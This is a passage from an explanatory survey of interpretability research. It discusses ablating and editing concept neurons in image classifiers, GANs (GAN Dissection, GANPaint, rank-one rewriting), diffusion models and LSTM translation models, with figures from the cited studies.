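| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

A network that never answered "ski resort" would score 50 percent in the middle column, so without the top 20 units this network could hardly recognise ski resorts. Results were similar for other kinds of scene. Removing the top 20 units for a class left an average balanced accuracy of 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

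Removing the 20 units also reduced accuracy on scenes other than ski resorts. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, but a network that went from recognising every ski resort to recognising none would lose only 100/365, or 0.27 points.

Keeping only the top 20 units usefully complements removing them. Accuracy can fall after an ablation because the zeros disrupt later layers, but this cannot explain why accuracy stays high with the other 492 units set to zero. The remaining information must come from the 20 units that were kept. However, balanced accuracy is a lenient measure here, because a network that classified every glacier as a ski resort would lose very little of it when glaciers are only one of 364 other scene types.

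Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units for their effect on accuracy, not because they matched concepts. To see whether importance and concept matching were related, they counted how many classes had each unit among their four most important. The average was just under three classes per unit (4 × 365 places shared among 512 units). Units important to many classes matched concepts better than units important to one or none. Perhaps this is because concepts such as snow and trees are useful for recognizing many scenes, while a unit that helps with only one scene can respond to whatever mixture of things distinguishes it.

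### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture altered so slightly that it looks the same to people, but a classifier mislabels it. Bau and colleagues altered a picture of a ski resort so that VGG-16 classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas became active where the picture showed none of these. Across 1,000 altered pictures, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original class or the wrong one.

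Thus a method other than ablation also supports the ranking of units. The result is weaker evidence about concepts, because an attack must change this layer's activations to change the answer, and it will tend to change the most influential ones. The result also shows that a unit can stop matching its concept. The bed units' activations tracked the presence of beds in ordinary photographs, but not in pictures designed to fool the network.

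### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation damages a network that has already learned to use a unit. It can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α · (mean class selectivity of the units)

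Training makes the units less selective when α is negative and more selective when it is positive. The index comes from the 2018 study.

Lowering selectivity did not harm accuracy much and sometimes improved it. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 51.57 to 53.60 percent as mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. The network was still as accurate as a normally trained one at a selectivity of 0.12, and got clearly worse only below about 0.10. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 points when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the usual level. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and at a strong setting the ResNet-18 was only about 25 percent accurate.

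A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to mixtures of units, as a rotation would. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective mixtures in each layer. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. The penalty seems to have removed selectivity from most of the network, but in those two layers it may only have moved selectivity from single units to mixtures.

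So a classifier can do well without very selective units. This does not conflict with the ablation results, because a network may depend on its waterfall unit even if a different network could recognise waterfalls without one. The experiment measured class selectivity and overall accuracy, so it does not show whether the penalised networks still had units for things like snow, or whether accuracy fell on particular classes.

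Ranadive and colleagues conclude that many selective units in the earlier layers are left over from a stage of training when the network needed them. They found that class selectivity rises sharply during the first pass through the training pictures, then falls in all but the last group of layers. A strong penalty on selectivity in those earlier groups harmed accuracy if it applied from the start, but made little difference if it began after the first pass.

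### What ablation can miss

Zero may be an unnatural value for a unit. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways replacing a value can do harm. Deletion removes information the network needs, while spoofing supplies wrong information. Setting a snow unit to zero on a picture of a ski resort does both, because the later layers lose evidence of snow and also receive the value they would normally get from a picture without snow. Other replacements can create combinations of activations that never occurred in training.

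To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson optimize for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component. They tested this on GPT-2-small, a small language model, in a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero and 33.0 percent as much as the component's mean. Most of the damage from zero ablation therefore came from the replacement value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also describes zero ablation as too aggressive for transformers, where later components read from the same residual stream and may receive inputs unlike any from training.

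These results are for attention heads and whole MLP layers, and may not apply to image classifiers. A unit that replaces negative values with zero often outputs zero anyway. In their CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean.

Leavitt and Morcos warn that ablation can also make a unit look unimportant because other units carry the same information. They cite Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), who agreed with Morcos and colleagues about single units but, after removing units in groups, found signs that selectivity is beneficial. How much units duplicate each other depends on how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout, which randomly switches off half the layer's units at each training step. Removing any one unit then did much less damage to the class it affected most.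 The network was only 2 points less accurate than one trained without dropout, so it must still have had most of the information, but spread over more units.

Some units matter only in combination. If a network outputs "ski resort" only when a snow unit and a house unit are both active, removing either one does as much damage as removing both. Adding up the effects of removing each unit separately would then count the same loss twice.

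*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) proposes a way to study combinations. A mask m assigns each unit a one (keep) or a zero (remove). If all masks are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a mask, given a correct answer, proportional to how often the network is correct with that mask:

P(m | task, correct) ∝ P(correct | task, m)

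The importance of unit i is then 1 − H(m_i), where H(m_i) is the entropy, in bits, of whether successful masks keep the unit. If both units are necessary, only the mask that keeps both succeeds, and each unit has an importance of one. If either unit is enough, three of the four masks succeed and each unit is kept in two of those three, so its importance is about 0.08. Removing one unit at a time would have given each an importance of zero. The distribution also shows the redundancy, because no successful mask removes both units. However, a layer of 512 units has 2^512 masks, so researchers could only try a tiny sample for a network like VGG-16.

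## Do concept neurons in an image generator cause the objects they match?

In the image generators researchers have tested, small sets of neurons do cause the objects they match, but they rarely control them completely. In one generator of church pictures, removing the 20 units that best matched trees eliminated about half of the tree pixels. Generators are convenient for these tests because removing units changes a picture instead of a label, so people can see what disappears and what remains.

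In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, each trained to draw one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. A tree unit in a classifier responds to trees in the picture it receives, but a tree unit in a generator is active before the picture exists, so it cannot be detecting trees in it. The unit still may not draw the trees, because an earlier layer might activate both this unit and the units that draw them.

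### Matching units to generated objects

Generated pictures come without object labels, so Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network to label the pixels. The network could recognise 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They also treated the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object as separate parts. They computed each unit's IoU with each concept, much as they had done for classifiers.

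They chose the threshold for a unit's mask differently, though. In the classifiers, every mask covered 0.5 percent of the pixels. Here each pair of unit u and concept c has its own threshold:

t_(u,c) = the t that maximises I(a_u > t; s_c) / H(a_u > t, s_c)

In this formula, a_u > t is true when a pixel is inside the unit's mask, and s_c indicates whether the segmentation network assigns the pixel to the concept. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and the joint entropy H is the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 1 if the mask and the trees coincide exactly, and 0 if they are independent. If trees cover 20 percent of the pixels, a mask that covers 0.5 percent and lies entirely inside the trees has a ratio of only about 0.015. The formula therefore favours masks about as large as the object.

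This partly explains why some scores are higher than those of the classifier units. Unit 65 in layer3 of a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and unit 37 in layer4 of a living-room generator matched sofas with 0.29. The tables varied in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the unit does not simply match one pattern of pixels. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and layer4 of the living-room generator had 65 sofa units.

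To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe all 512 units in layer4 of the living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The program gave 154 of these units a label with an IoU above 0.05, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels. Some disagreements arose because people saw only the 20 pictures that activated a unit most. For example, they called unit 118 a sofa unit, but across 1,000 pictures it matched ceilings more often. Unit 11 was active on white bars at the top and bottom of the picture. The program had no confident label for it because the segmentation network had no such category.

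The segmentation network can also mislabel unrealistic pictures. In an older generator of bedroom pictures, its labels matched some units to sky, ground and buildings. Most of these matches disappeared when the researchers left out the units whose most activating pictures looked least realistic.

### Object units by layer and training method

Object units are most common in the middle of the generator. The living-room generator has 14 internal convolutional layers. In the first, almost no units matched objects, though two tended to match the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts, while units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. In classifiers, object detectors are most common near the output, which is consistent with the fact that a classifier takes pixels as input while a generator produces them as output.

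Many units match parts instead of whole objects. The conference-room generator had separate units for a person's head and body. In a kitchen generator that Bau and colleagues examined in 2020, layer5 had 41 units for parts and 19 for whole objects.

The researchers also compared three versions of the Progressive GAN. The first change gave the second network, which judges the pictures during training, information about how much the pictures in a batch differ. With this change, units matched over 40 percent more kinds of objects, parts and materials. The second change rescaled the activations at each position to a fixed overall size, and the number of units that matched a concept rose by 19 percent. The pictures also became more realistic with each change. Three versions of one architecture are little evidence that better generators have more concept units in general. In the classifiers described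 above, batch normalization reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose slightly.

### Forcing units on and off

To test for causes, Bau and colleagues split the generator at one layer. The first part turns the random input z into the layer's activations r, and the second part, f, turns r into the picture. They chose a set of units U and a set of positions P, and drew two altered versions of each picture:

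x_a = f(r, with the units U at positions P set to 0)

x_i = f(r, with the units U at positions P set to k)

The constant k has one value for each unit and depends on the class of object. For doors, it is the unit's mean activation at positions where the picture has a door. The average causal effect (ACE) of the units on class c is the difference between the two versions in how much of the class they contain:

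ACE(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

E is the mean over many pictures and positions. The researchers divide the result by how common the class normally is, so that rare and common classes can be compared.

Suppose doors normally cover 2 percent of the pixels, but forcing the units on raises this to 5 percent and forcing them off lowers it to 0.5 percent. The ACE is then 4.5 percentage points, or 2.25 after dividing by the normal 2 percent. If forcing the units off had left the doors at 2 percent, the normalized ACE would still have been 1.5. Units can therefore have a high ACE because they can add doors, even if the generator draws its usual doors without them. It therefore helps to look at removal and insertion separately, as most of the experiments below do.

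Single units rarely had much effect, so the researchers looked for sets. A layer of 512 units has far too many sets of 20 to try them all. Instead, they gave each unit a strength α_u between 0 and 1 and allowed partial interventions. At the chosen positions, the activations become

(1 − α) ⊙ r for partial ablation, and

α ⊙ k + (1 − α) ⊙ r for partial insertion.

A unit with α_u = 0 keeps its value, and one with α_u = 1 is fully forced. Because the strengths vary continuously, gradient descent can improve all of them at once. It minimises

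−ACE(α → c) + λ‖α‖

in which the second term penalises large strengths, so that only useful units keep them. The search starts with strengths proportional to each unit's IoU for the class. Half of the positions it uses contain the object. The other half do not, but would if all 512 units were set to k. At the end, the researchers keep the 20 units with the highest strengths.

### Why the best matches are not the strongest causes

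Bau and colleagues removed increasingly large sets of units from the church generator and measured how many trees remained. Removing units chosen by the search eliminated more trees than removing the same number of units with the highest IoU for trees.

IoU measures how well a unit's activations match the finished picture, not how the layers in between use them. Suppose one unit is active exactly where the trees are but has tiny weights in the next layer. Another covers only half of the trees, but the next layer depends on it heavily. The first has the higher IoU, yet removing the second removes more trees. IoU also scores units one at a time, so the 20 best matches may largely repeat each other. The search instead looks for units that work well together.

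The comparison favours the search because it optimised almost the same quantity that the researchers then measured. IoU is still a useful guide. In 2020, Bau and colleagues skipped the search and removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees, which reduced the number of tree pixels across 10,000 pictures by 53.3 percent.

So these units cause trees, but almost half of the tree pixels did not depend on them. Similarly, a threshold on the highest activation of a window unit in the kitchen generator predicted with 78.2 percent accuracy whether a picture would have a large window. But the generator often produced windows while this unit was inactive, presumably through other units.

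### Artifact units

Generators sometimes draw distorted patches that resemble no object. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures, out of a sample of 1,000, that most activated each of the 512 units in layer4, and marked the units whose pictures had obvious flaws. They found 20 such units in about ten minutes, then set them to zero.

They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses features from an image classifier to compare the statistics of generated pictures with those of photographs. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. Removing the 20 units reduced the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired picture more realistic than the original in 72.4 percent of comparisons, against 49.9 percent for random removal. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the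 same work, reports different figures with the same pattern. There, the repair reduced the FID from 52.87 to 32.11, and people preferred the repaired picture in 79.0 percent of comparisons.

The random removals are an important control because zero may be an unnatural value for a unit. Setting 20 random units to zero hardly affected these pictures, so the improvement must come from which units the researchers chose. The test used 10,000 generated pictures that strongly activated the artifact units and were therefore likely to have flaws, so the average picture would improve less.

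The researchers also found artifact units automatically. For each unit, they computed the FID of the 10,000 pictures, out of 200,000, that activated it most. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were among those that people had marked. Removing the 20 worst units reduced the FID to 27.6, nearly as much as removing the marked ones.

### Objects that disappear and objects that shrink

In the conference-room generator, removing 20 units for each class erased most of the people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller and fewer. Windows were harder to remove from other kinds of scenes, and sometimes a painting appeared where the window had been. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as tables were in conference rooms.

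Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when rooms of that type always contain it. Every conference room has chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. This is plausible, but the limit of 20 units could also explain the difference. An object that appears in every training picture may have more units, just as the dining-room generator had 31 for tables in a single layer. If so, removing 40 or 60 units should erase the chairs. If the chairs remained, the generator would have to be producing them in some other way.

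When trees disappeared from the church pictures, walls and windows appeared in their place. Bau and colleagues took this as a sign that the generator computes parts of the building that the finished picture hides. It may instead compute them only after the trees are gone, by continuing the wall on either side. The new walls would be stronger evidence for the first explanation if they had details that nobody could guess from the visible parts of the building.

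The other objects in these pictures stayed much the same, so the tree units seem fairly specific. But the ACE counts only the pixels of one class, so a high value does not rule out effects on other classes. In the kitchen generator, for example, activating the window units adds windows but also reflections on shiny tabletops, which make the picture more realistic.

### Doors in walls and doors in the sky

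Activating the right units can still fail to insert an object. Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in layer4 of the church generator to their typical value for doors, at one position at a time. The layer has only 8 × 8 positions, so each corresponds to a sizeable patch of the picture. On a building, a door usually appeared, and its size, angle, material and style suited the wall around it. Positions that already had a window worked best. Activating the units near an existing door could make that door larger. In the sky or on a tree, the same values produced no door.

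In 2020, Bau and colleagues repeated the test at every position of 10,000 pictures and found the same pattern. The units seem to make a door more likely at a position, while the surroundings determine whether it appears and what it looks like. The units do not contain a picture of a door, since identical values led to many different doors.

Bau and colleagues measured how forcing the door units on changed each later layer, to find where the effect disappeared when no door appeared in the image. They divided each unit's change by that unit's mean absolute activation, so that units with large values would not dominate, and averaged the results for each layer. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer12. In layer14, it was larger when the door units had been forced on near a building than near trees or sky.

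They say that later layers veto the door, but leave open how the suppression works and why a door cannot appear in the sky. Their measurements show that the same change in layer4 has different effects later on, but do not identify the units or weights responsible. "Veto" may also be too strong. Forcing 20 units on does not change the other 492 units at that position or any units at neighbouring positions, and these still indicate sky. The door may fail to appear because this evidence outweighs the 20 door units, without any mechanism that specifically blocks doors in the sky. Raising the door units to higher values would help distinguish these two explanations, although very high values could distort the picture in other ways.

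The choice of units may also matter. The search that selected the 20 units used only positions where a door was present or would appear if all 512 units were forced on. Sky positions that met neither condition did not affect the selection, so a different set of units might work better there.

### GANPaint

Bau and colleagues turned these interventions into a drawing program called GANPaint. Each button, such as "door" or "dome", stands for a set of 20 neurons, which the program forces on or off wherever the user paints. At first, it worked only on pictures the generator had made.

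Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, extended it to photographs. The program first looks for layer4 activations z from which the generator redraws the photograph as closely as possible. It then edits them:

z_e = (1 − α_c) ⊙ z + α_c ⊙ (s · p_c)

The mask α_c is one for the units of class c at the painted positions and zero elsewhere. The vector p_c holds the average activations for that class, and s sets the strength. Setting s = 0 erases the object, and a positive s adds one. If p_c instead comes from another picture, the new dome or tree partly resembles the one in that picture.

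The generator cannot redraw most photographs exactly, so an edit would also change the rest of the picture. To prevent this, the researchers kept the early layers fixed and trained a small network to adjust the later ones until the unpainted parts matched the photograph. This works because the early layers determine which objects appear and where, while the later ones determine details such as edges and colours. Each edit took up to 30 seconds.

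Redrawing photographs also shows which concepts a generator lacks. When the church generator redrew street scenes, it left out people and vehicles, so its units can't be used to paint them. Removing chairs was again unreliable and left distorted shapes like chair legs.

### Rewriting a rule in the weights

Forcing units changes only the current picture, so the program must repeat it for each new one. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) instead changes the weights, so that every later picture follows the new rule. It also edits directions rather than single units.

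"Rewriting a Deep Generative Model" treats a convolutional layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A key k is the list of activations at one position in the layer below, and its value v is the small pattern of activations that the layer's weights W produce from it, so v = Wk. Similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys, so giving one key k* a new value v* could replace every spire with a treetop.

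The new weights W₁ should satisfy W₁k* = v* while changing the values for all other keys as little as possible. If C is the sum of kkᵀ over the existing keys, this least-squares problem has the solution

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The added matrix has rank one, so every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers, C⁻¹k*. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by Λ(k*ᵀC⁻¹k). This change is small when k has little in common with k*, after allowing for how the units usually vary together. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so the researchers kept the direction C⁻¹k* and found Λ by optimisation.

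Setting a unit to zero is a special case of such an edit, because it has the same effect as replacing that unit's column of W with zeros, which is a change of rank one. The new method can use any direction, including one that combines all the units in the layer.

The researchers compared the two approaches on a generator of church images that sometimes drew watermarks, which it had learned from stock photographs. They marked the watermark text in ten pictures and found the units that correlated with it most.

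| Change to the generator | Watermarks in the middle, per 1,000 pictures | Watermarks at the bottom, per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| One rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 60 units also began to distort the rest of the picture, while the rank-one edit changed little besides the watermarks. One direction therefore captured the watermarks better than 60 units did. But the edit relied on the older method, because its target was a picture from which zeroing 30 units had already removed the text. The units were also chosen by correlation, and a search based on their causal effects might have found better ones.

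Other edits replaced one object with another. When the researchers changed domes into spires, 92 percent of the dome pixels changed as intended, compared with 41 percent when they retrained all the weights on the same examples. Retraining also altered the rest of the picture far more. In the kitchen generator, they reversed the link between windows and reflections, using 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether they had bright windows. After they changed one layer's weights in a single direction, adding a window made the tabletop darker. Forcing the window units on could not have done this, because the weights that act on those units determine how a window affects reflections. Later researchers used the same form of update to edit facts in language models.

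### "Concept neurons" in diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most image generation. They start with random noise and remove it in many steps, guided by a written prompt. The prompt affects the picture through cross-attention layers, which are the focus of most research on concept neurons in these models. Much of this research uses "neuron" to mean a single weight. A weight stays the same for every picture, so it has no activation to compare with trees or doors.

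Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, looked for neurons in this sense in Stable Diffusion, a widely used model. They began with a few photographs of one subject, such as a particular cat, and an error L that is low when the model can draw that cat without forgetting what other cats look like. Reducing a weight θ by a small fraction ε changes the error as follows:

L((1 − ε)θ) ≈ L(θ) − ε · θ · ∂L/∂θ

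If θ · ∂L/∂θ is positive for a weight θ, shrinking that weight makes the model better at drawing the cat. Liu and colleagues added up this quantity at several points as they shrank the weight, and called the weight a concept neuron if the sum exceeded a threshold. When they set all these weights to zero, the model drew the cat in whatever setting the prompt described. When they set the weights for both a cat and a wooden pot to zero, the model drew the two together. After some further training, it could combine four subjects.

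Switching these units off makes the subject appear, the opposite of what happens with the tree units of a GAN. The method uses photographs of the subject to choose which weights to delete, so it resembles ordinary training in which the only permitted change is deletion. Liu and colleagues got similar pictures when they trained the same weights instead of deleting them. Their experiments show that changing a small share of the weights is enough to add a subject, which is useful. They do not show that the model already had neurons for that cat, which may not have been in its training data, and they give little evidence about how the model represented cats beforehand.

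Later work suggests that many of these neurons are shared between concepts. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the neurons selected for different prompts overlap heavily. Its method identifies "general neurons" that respond to a varied set of prompts and removes them from each concept's list. The neurons left on each list depend on which prompts the researchers included, much as a label from Network Dissection depends on the concepts in Broden.

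*Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) instead uses the overlap between concepts' neurons. It counts a weight as a concept neuron if changing it measurably alters how well the pictures match the concept, as scored by a separate network that compares pictures with text. This definition is causal, but a weight can meet it for many concepts at once. The paper builds a graph with stronger links between concepts that share more neuron strength, and describes concepts in the cross-attention layers as distributed across the weights.

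*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats each neuron as a list of weights with a size and a direction. Halving the weights in the cross-attention layers hardly affected pictures of cats, whereas a slight rotation of a whole layer changed what the model drew for "cat". Rotating each neuron separately damaged the pictures in general. The paper concludes that concepts depend more on the directions of the neurons than on their sizes. The demonstration used only one concept and does not show how many neurons "cat" depends on. Unlike in the AlexNet experiment, nothing undid the rotation afterwards, so the pictures should change whether the concept was in a few neurons or spread over all of them.

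## How were neurons found and changed in a translation model without labels?

Anthony Bau and colleagues searched for neurons without the labelled concepts that Network Dissection requires. They trained 18 language networks separately, most of them to translate, and looked for neurons that recurred from one network to another. The recurring neurons mattered for translation, and some tracked things people can name, such as parentheses or verb tense. The researchers turned past tense into present in 67 percent of attempts by changing a single neuron. They did use labels to test what many of the neurons track and to choose which ones to edit.

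### Eighteen models

The training text came from United Nations documents, which exist in several languages. Fifteen of the models translate from English, three each into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. The other three are auto-encoders, which reproduce the English sentence. For each language, each of the three models learned from a different set of 500,000 sentences.

All 18 models are LSTM encoder-decoders with attention. For each word it produces, the decoder uses a weighted average of the encoder's activations for all the source words. The encoder has two layers of 500 neurons, and Bau and colleagues studied the top layer. Because every encoder takes English input, they could run the same sentences through all the models and compare the neurons word by word.

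The researchers expected separately trained networks to learn similar properties, so that a neuron important for the task would have counterparts in other networks. But an unimportant neuron could have counterparts too, because any LSTM that reads English might pick up certain patterns easily, whether or not its decoder uses them. They therefore ranked the neurons by how strongly they recur across networks, then tested separately whether the highest-ranked ones matter.

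### Four ways to rank neurons

The simplest ranking, maximum correlation, scores a neuron by its closest match in any other model:

MaxCorr(x_i) = max over m′ and j of |ρ(x_i, x_j^(m′))|

Here x_i is the list of neuron i's activations on all the words of a text, x_j^(m′) is the same list for neuron j of another model m′, and ρ is the correlation between the two lists. The score ignores the sign of ρ because a neuron whose activation is high for past tense in one model may correspond to one whose activation is low for past tense in another. This ranking picks out anything that appears clearly in at least two models.

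Minimum correlation is stricter. It takes the neuron's closest match in each of the other models and keeps the weakest of these matches:

MinCorr(x_i) = min over m′ of (max over j of |ρ(x_i, x_j^(m′))|)

Suppose neuron A has a match of 0.9 in one model and 0.3 in another, while neuron B has matches of 0.7 and 0.6. Ranking by maximum correlation puts A first (0.9 against 0.7). Ranking by minimum correlation puts B first (0.6 against 0.3), because it favours neurons that recur in all the models.

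The first two rankings compare neurons one to one, so they can miss a property that one model represents in a single neuron and another spreads over several. If a neuron equals the sum of two independent, equally variable neurons in another model, it correlates with each of them at only 0.71. The third ranking handles such cases by using linear regression to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of all the neurons in another model. Neurons with smaller prediction errors rank higher.

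The fourth method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), ranks directions instead of neurons. It first reduces each model's activations to the directions that account for 99 percent of their variance. It then finds the pair of directions, one from each model, whose values correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on. A direction can rank highly even if no single neuron in either model resembles it.

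### Erasing the top neurons

To test the rankings, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder as usual, set some of its neurons to zero for every source word, then ran the decoder. They measured the damage with BLEU, a standard score for translation software that ranges from 0 to 100. BLEU is based on how many of the short runs of words in the output, usually one to four words long, also occur in a human translation of the same sentence. If the human translation is "the committee supported the efforts" and the program writes "the committee supports the efforts", four of the program's five words match, but only two of its four pairs of adjacent words do.

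In an English-Spanish model, erasing the top 50 neurons, a tenth of the layer, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, whichever of the three neuron rankings was used. Erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3 points. The other language pairs showed the same pattern. Neurons that recur across models therefore matter more to translation than neurons that do not.

Translation was even more sensitive to removing SVCCA directions. Removing the top five, or 1 percent, lowered the score by about 15 points. Part of the reason may be that removing a direction removes its information from every neuron that shares it, while erasing a neuron leaves any copies in other neurons.

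Whether a neuron recurs across models provides information that simple statistics on its activity in a single model miss. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2019), a companion study by the same six researchers, tested this on larger translation models by ranking one model's neurons by variance and by distance from the mean. Fewer than a tenth of the top 50 neurons in these rankings were also in the top 50 by maximum correlation, and erasing the top neurons in these rankings did less damage than erasing those with the highest maximum correlation.

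Some of the damage may still come from the value zero itself. In one of their models, Dalvi and colleagues found a position neuron that is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Setting this neuron to zero gives every word a mid-sentence value, an example of what Li and Janson later called spoofing. Position neurons were common near the top of the rankings.

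### What the top neurons track

To see what a neuron responds to, Bau and colleagues measured how much of the variance in its activation is explained by the word's position in the sentence, and how much by the word itself. For neuron 464 in the English-Spanish model, position explains 92 percent. For neuron 260, which responds to "and", "or" and similar words, the word itself explains 94 percent. The table groups the ten highest-ranked neurons, or directions for SVCCA, by which of the two explains more than half of their variance.

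| Ranking | Position | The word itself | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum correlation | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum correlation | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Regression | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The methods that combine many neurons mostly find word identity, while minimum correlation mostly finds position. Bau and colleagues suggest that a few neurons can represent position because it is simple, but that the network spreads a word's many properties over many neurons.

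The neurons in the "neither" column are the most interesting for language because they depend on context. One is active on the words that follow "and" or "or". The other three mark where noun phrases begin or continue. All 15 translation models had a neuron that predicted, with 64 to 78 percent accuracy, whether a word begins a noun phrase, continues one or is outside one. This accuracy is hard to judge without the score for always guessing the most common of the three answers.

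Parentheses gave a clearer result. For each neuron, the researchers fitted one bell curve to its activations inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets and another to its activations outside, then assigned each word to the likelier curve. They scored the result by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of words assigned to the inside that really were inside with the share of inside words that were correctly assigned. The best neuron in one English-Spanish model scored 0.66, and the second-best only 0.23. In ten of the 15 translation models, the second-best neuron scored less than half as much as the best, so one neuron mostly tracks whether a word is inside parentheses. Exceptions included a French model whose two best neurons scored 0.35 and 0.33. Maximum correlation, which used no information about parentheses, still ranked the best parentheses neuron among its top 40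 in 13 of the 15 models.

A neuron in an English-Arabic model followed verb tense, with an F1 of 0.66. It was positive on present-tense verbs such as "recalls" and negative on past-tense ones such as "published". These encoders build each word from its letters, so the neuron could have been detecting the endings "-s" and "-ed". It was weakly positive on plural nouns such as "videos", which fits this explanation, but it was also negative on "held", which has neither ending.

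Most of the other translation models had a counterpart to the tense neuron that also predicted tense well. The counterparts in the auto-encoders correlated with the original neuron more weakly, and Bau and colleagues concluded that tense emerges in networks that translate but not in those that copy. Their figures only partly support this. In two auto-encoders, the counterpart was useless for predicting tense, but in the third it was the network's best tense neuron, with an F1 of 0.51.

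The search without labels also found a neuron that responds to numbers at the start of a sentence but not elsewhere, apparently to detect numbered lists. Few people would have thought to label this in advance. Another neuron, in the English-Spanish model, is positive on English words like "islands" and "measures", whose Spanish translations are feminine, and negative on words like "states" and "principles", whose translations are masculine. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so the encoder has already computed something about the Spanish words before the decoder writes any.

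### Editing tense, number and gender

Bau and colleagues wanted to control translations partly because of gender bias. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", yet in 2018 Google Translate translated sentences of the same form as "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". If a single neuron determined the gender of a translated word, a user who knew the right gender could set it by changing that neuron's activation.

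The procedure begins with labels. A tagging program marks the tense, number or gender of words in both languages, and an alignment program works out which source word corresponds to which translated word. For each encoder neuron, the researchers then measured how well its activation on the source word predicts the property of the translated word. They took the best one or more neurons and, on every source word with the property they wanted to change, replaced the activation with

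α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where the paper defines μ₁ as the neuron's mean activation for the property they are changing from, and μ₂ as its mean for the property they are changing to. The decoder then wrote the translation from the altered activations. An edit counted as a success if the translated word aligned with the source word had the desired property.

Suppose a neuron averages −0.4 on past-tense verbs and 0.2 on present-tense ones, and we want to change past to present. Then μ₁ − μ₂ = −0.6. With β = −1, the new activation is −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, the average for the present tense. With β = −2, it is 0.8, well above that average. A positive β would move the neuron further towards the past. The definition may contain a mistake, since the formula would look more natural with the two means swapped, so that a positive β exaggerated the target.

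| Change in English-Spanish translations | Neurons edited | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number (singular or plural) | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

These are the best rates the researchers found, and changing more neurons did not improve the rates for number or gender. At the best rate for tense, the translations lost about 2 BLEU points. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because even a correct change of tense makes the output differ from the human translation.

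When the neuron's value was changed to turn past tense into present, 7 percent of the verbs stayed in the past and 25 percent aligned with no word in either tense. In the opposite direction, 8 percent stayed in the present and 42 percent ended up with neither tense. Changing the neuron's value therefore removed the original tense more reliably than it produced the intended one.

Bau and colleagues suspect that number and gender are harder to control because the network spreads them over more neurons. Gender may also be harder to control because most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the decoder can often change it only by choosing a different noun. In one example, the translation of "The interested parties" changed from feminine *partes* to masculine *partidos*, which usually means political parties. Many nouns have no close synonym of the other gender, so an edit could fail for them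 even if the network kept gender in a single neuron.

The success criterion is also lenient, because a count based only on grammatical number would treat a correct translation and a nonsensical one as equal successes. When the researchers raised the value of a number neuron as the model translated the same phrase, *Las partes interesadas* became the correct singular *La parte interesada*. The article and adjective changed along with the noun, probably because the decoder has learned to make them agree. At higher values, the output became *Gran útil* ("great useful"), which is nonsense but still singular.

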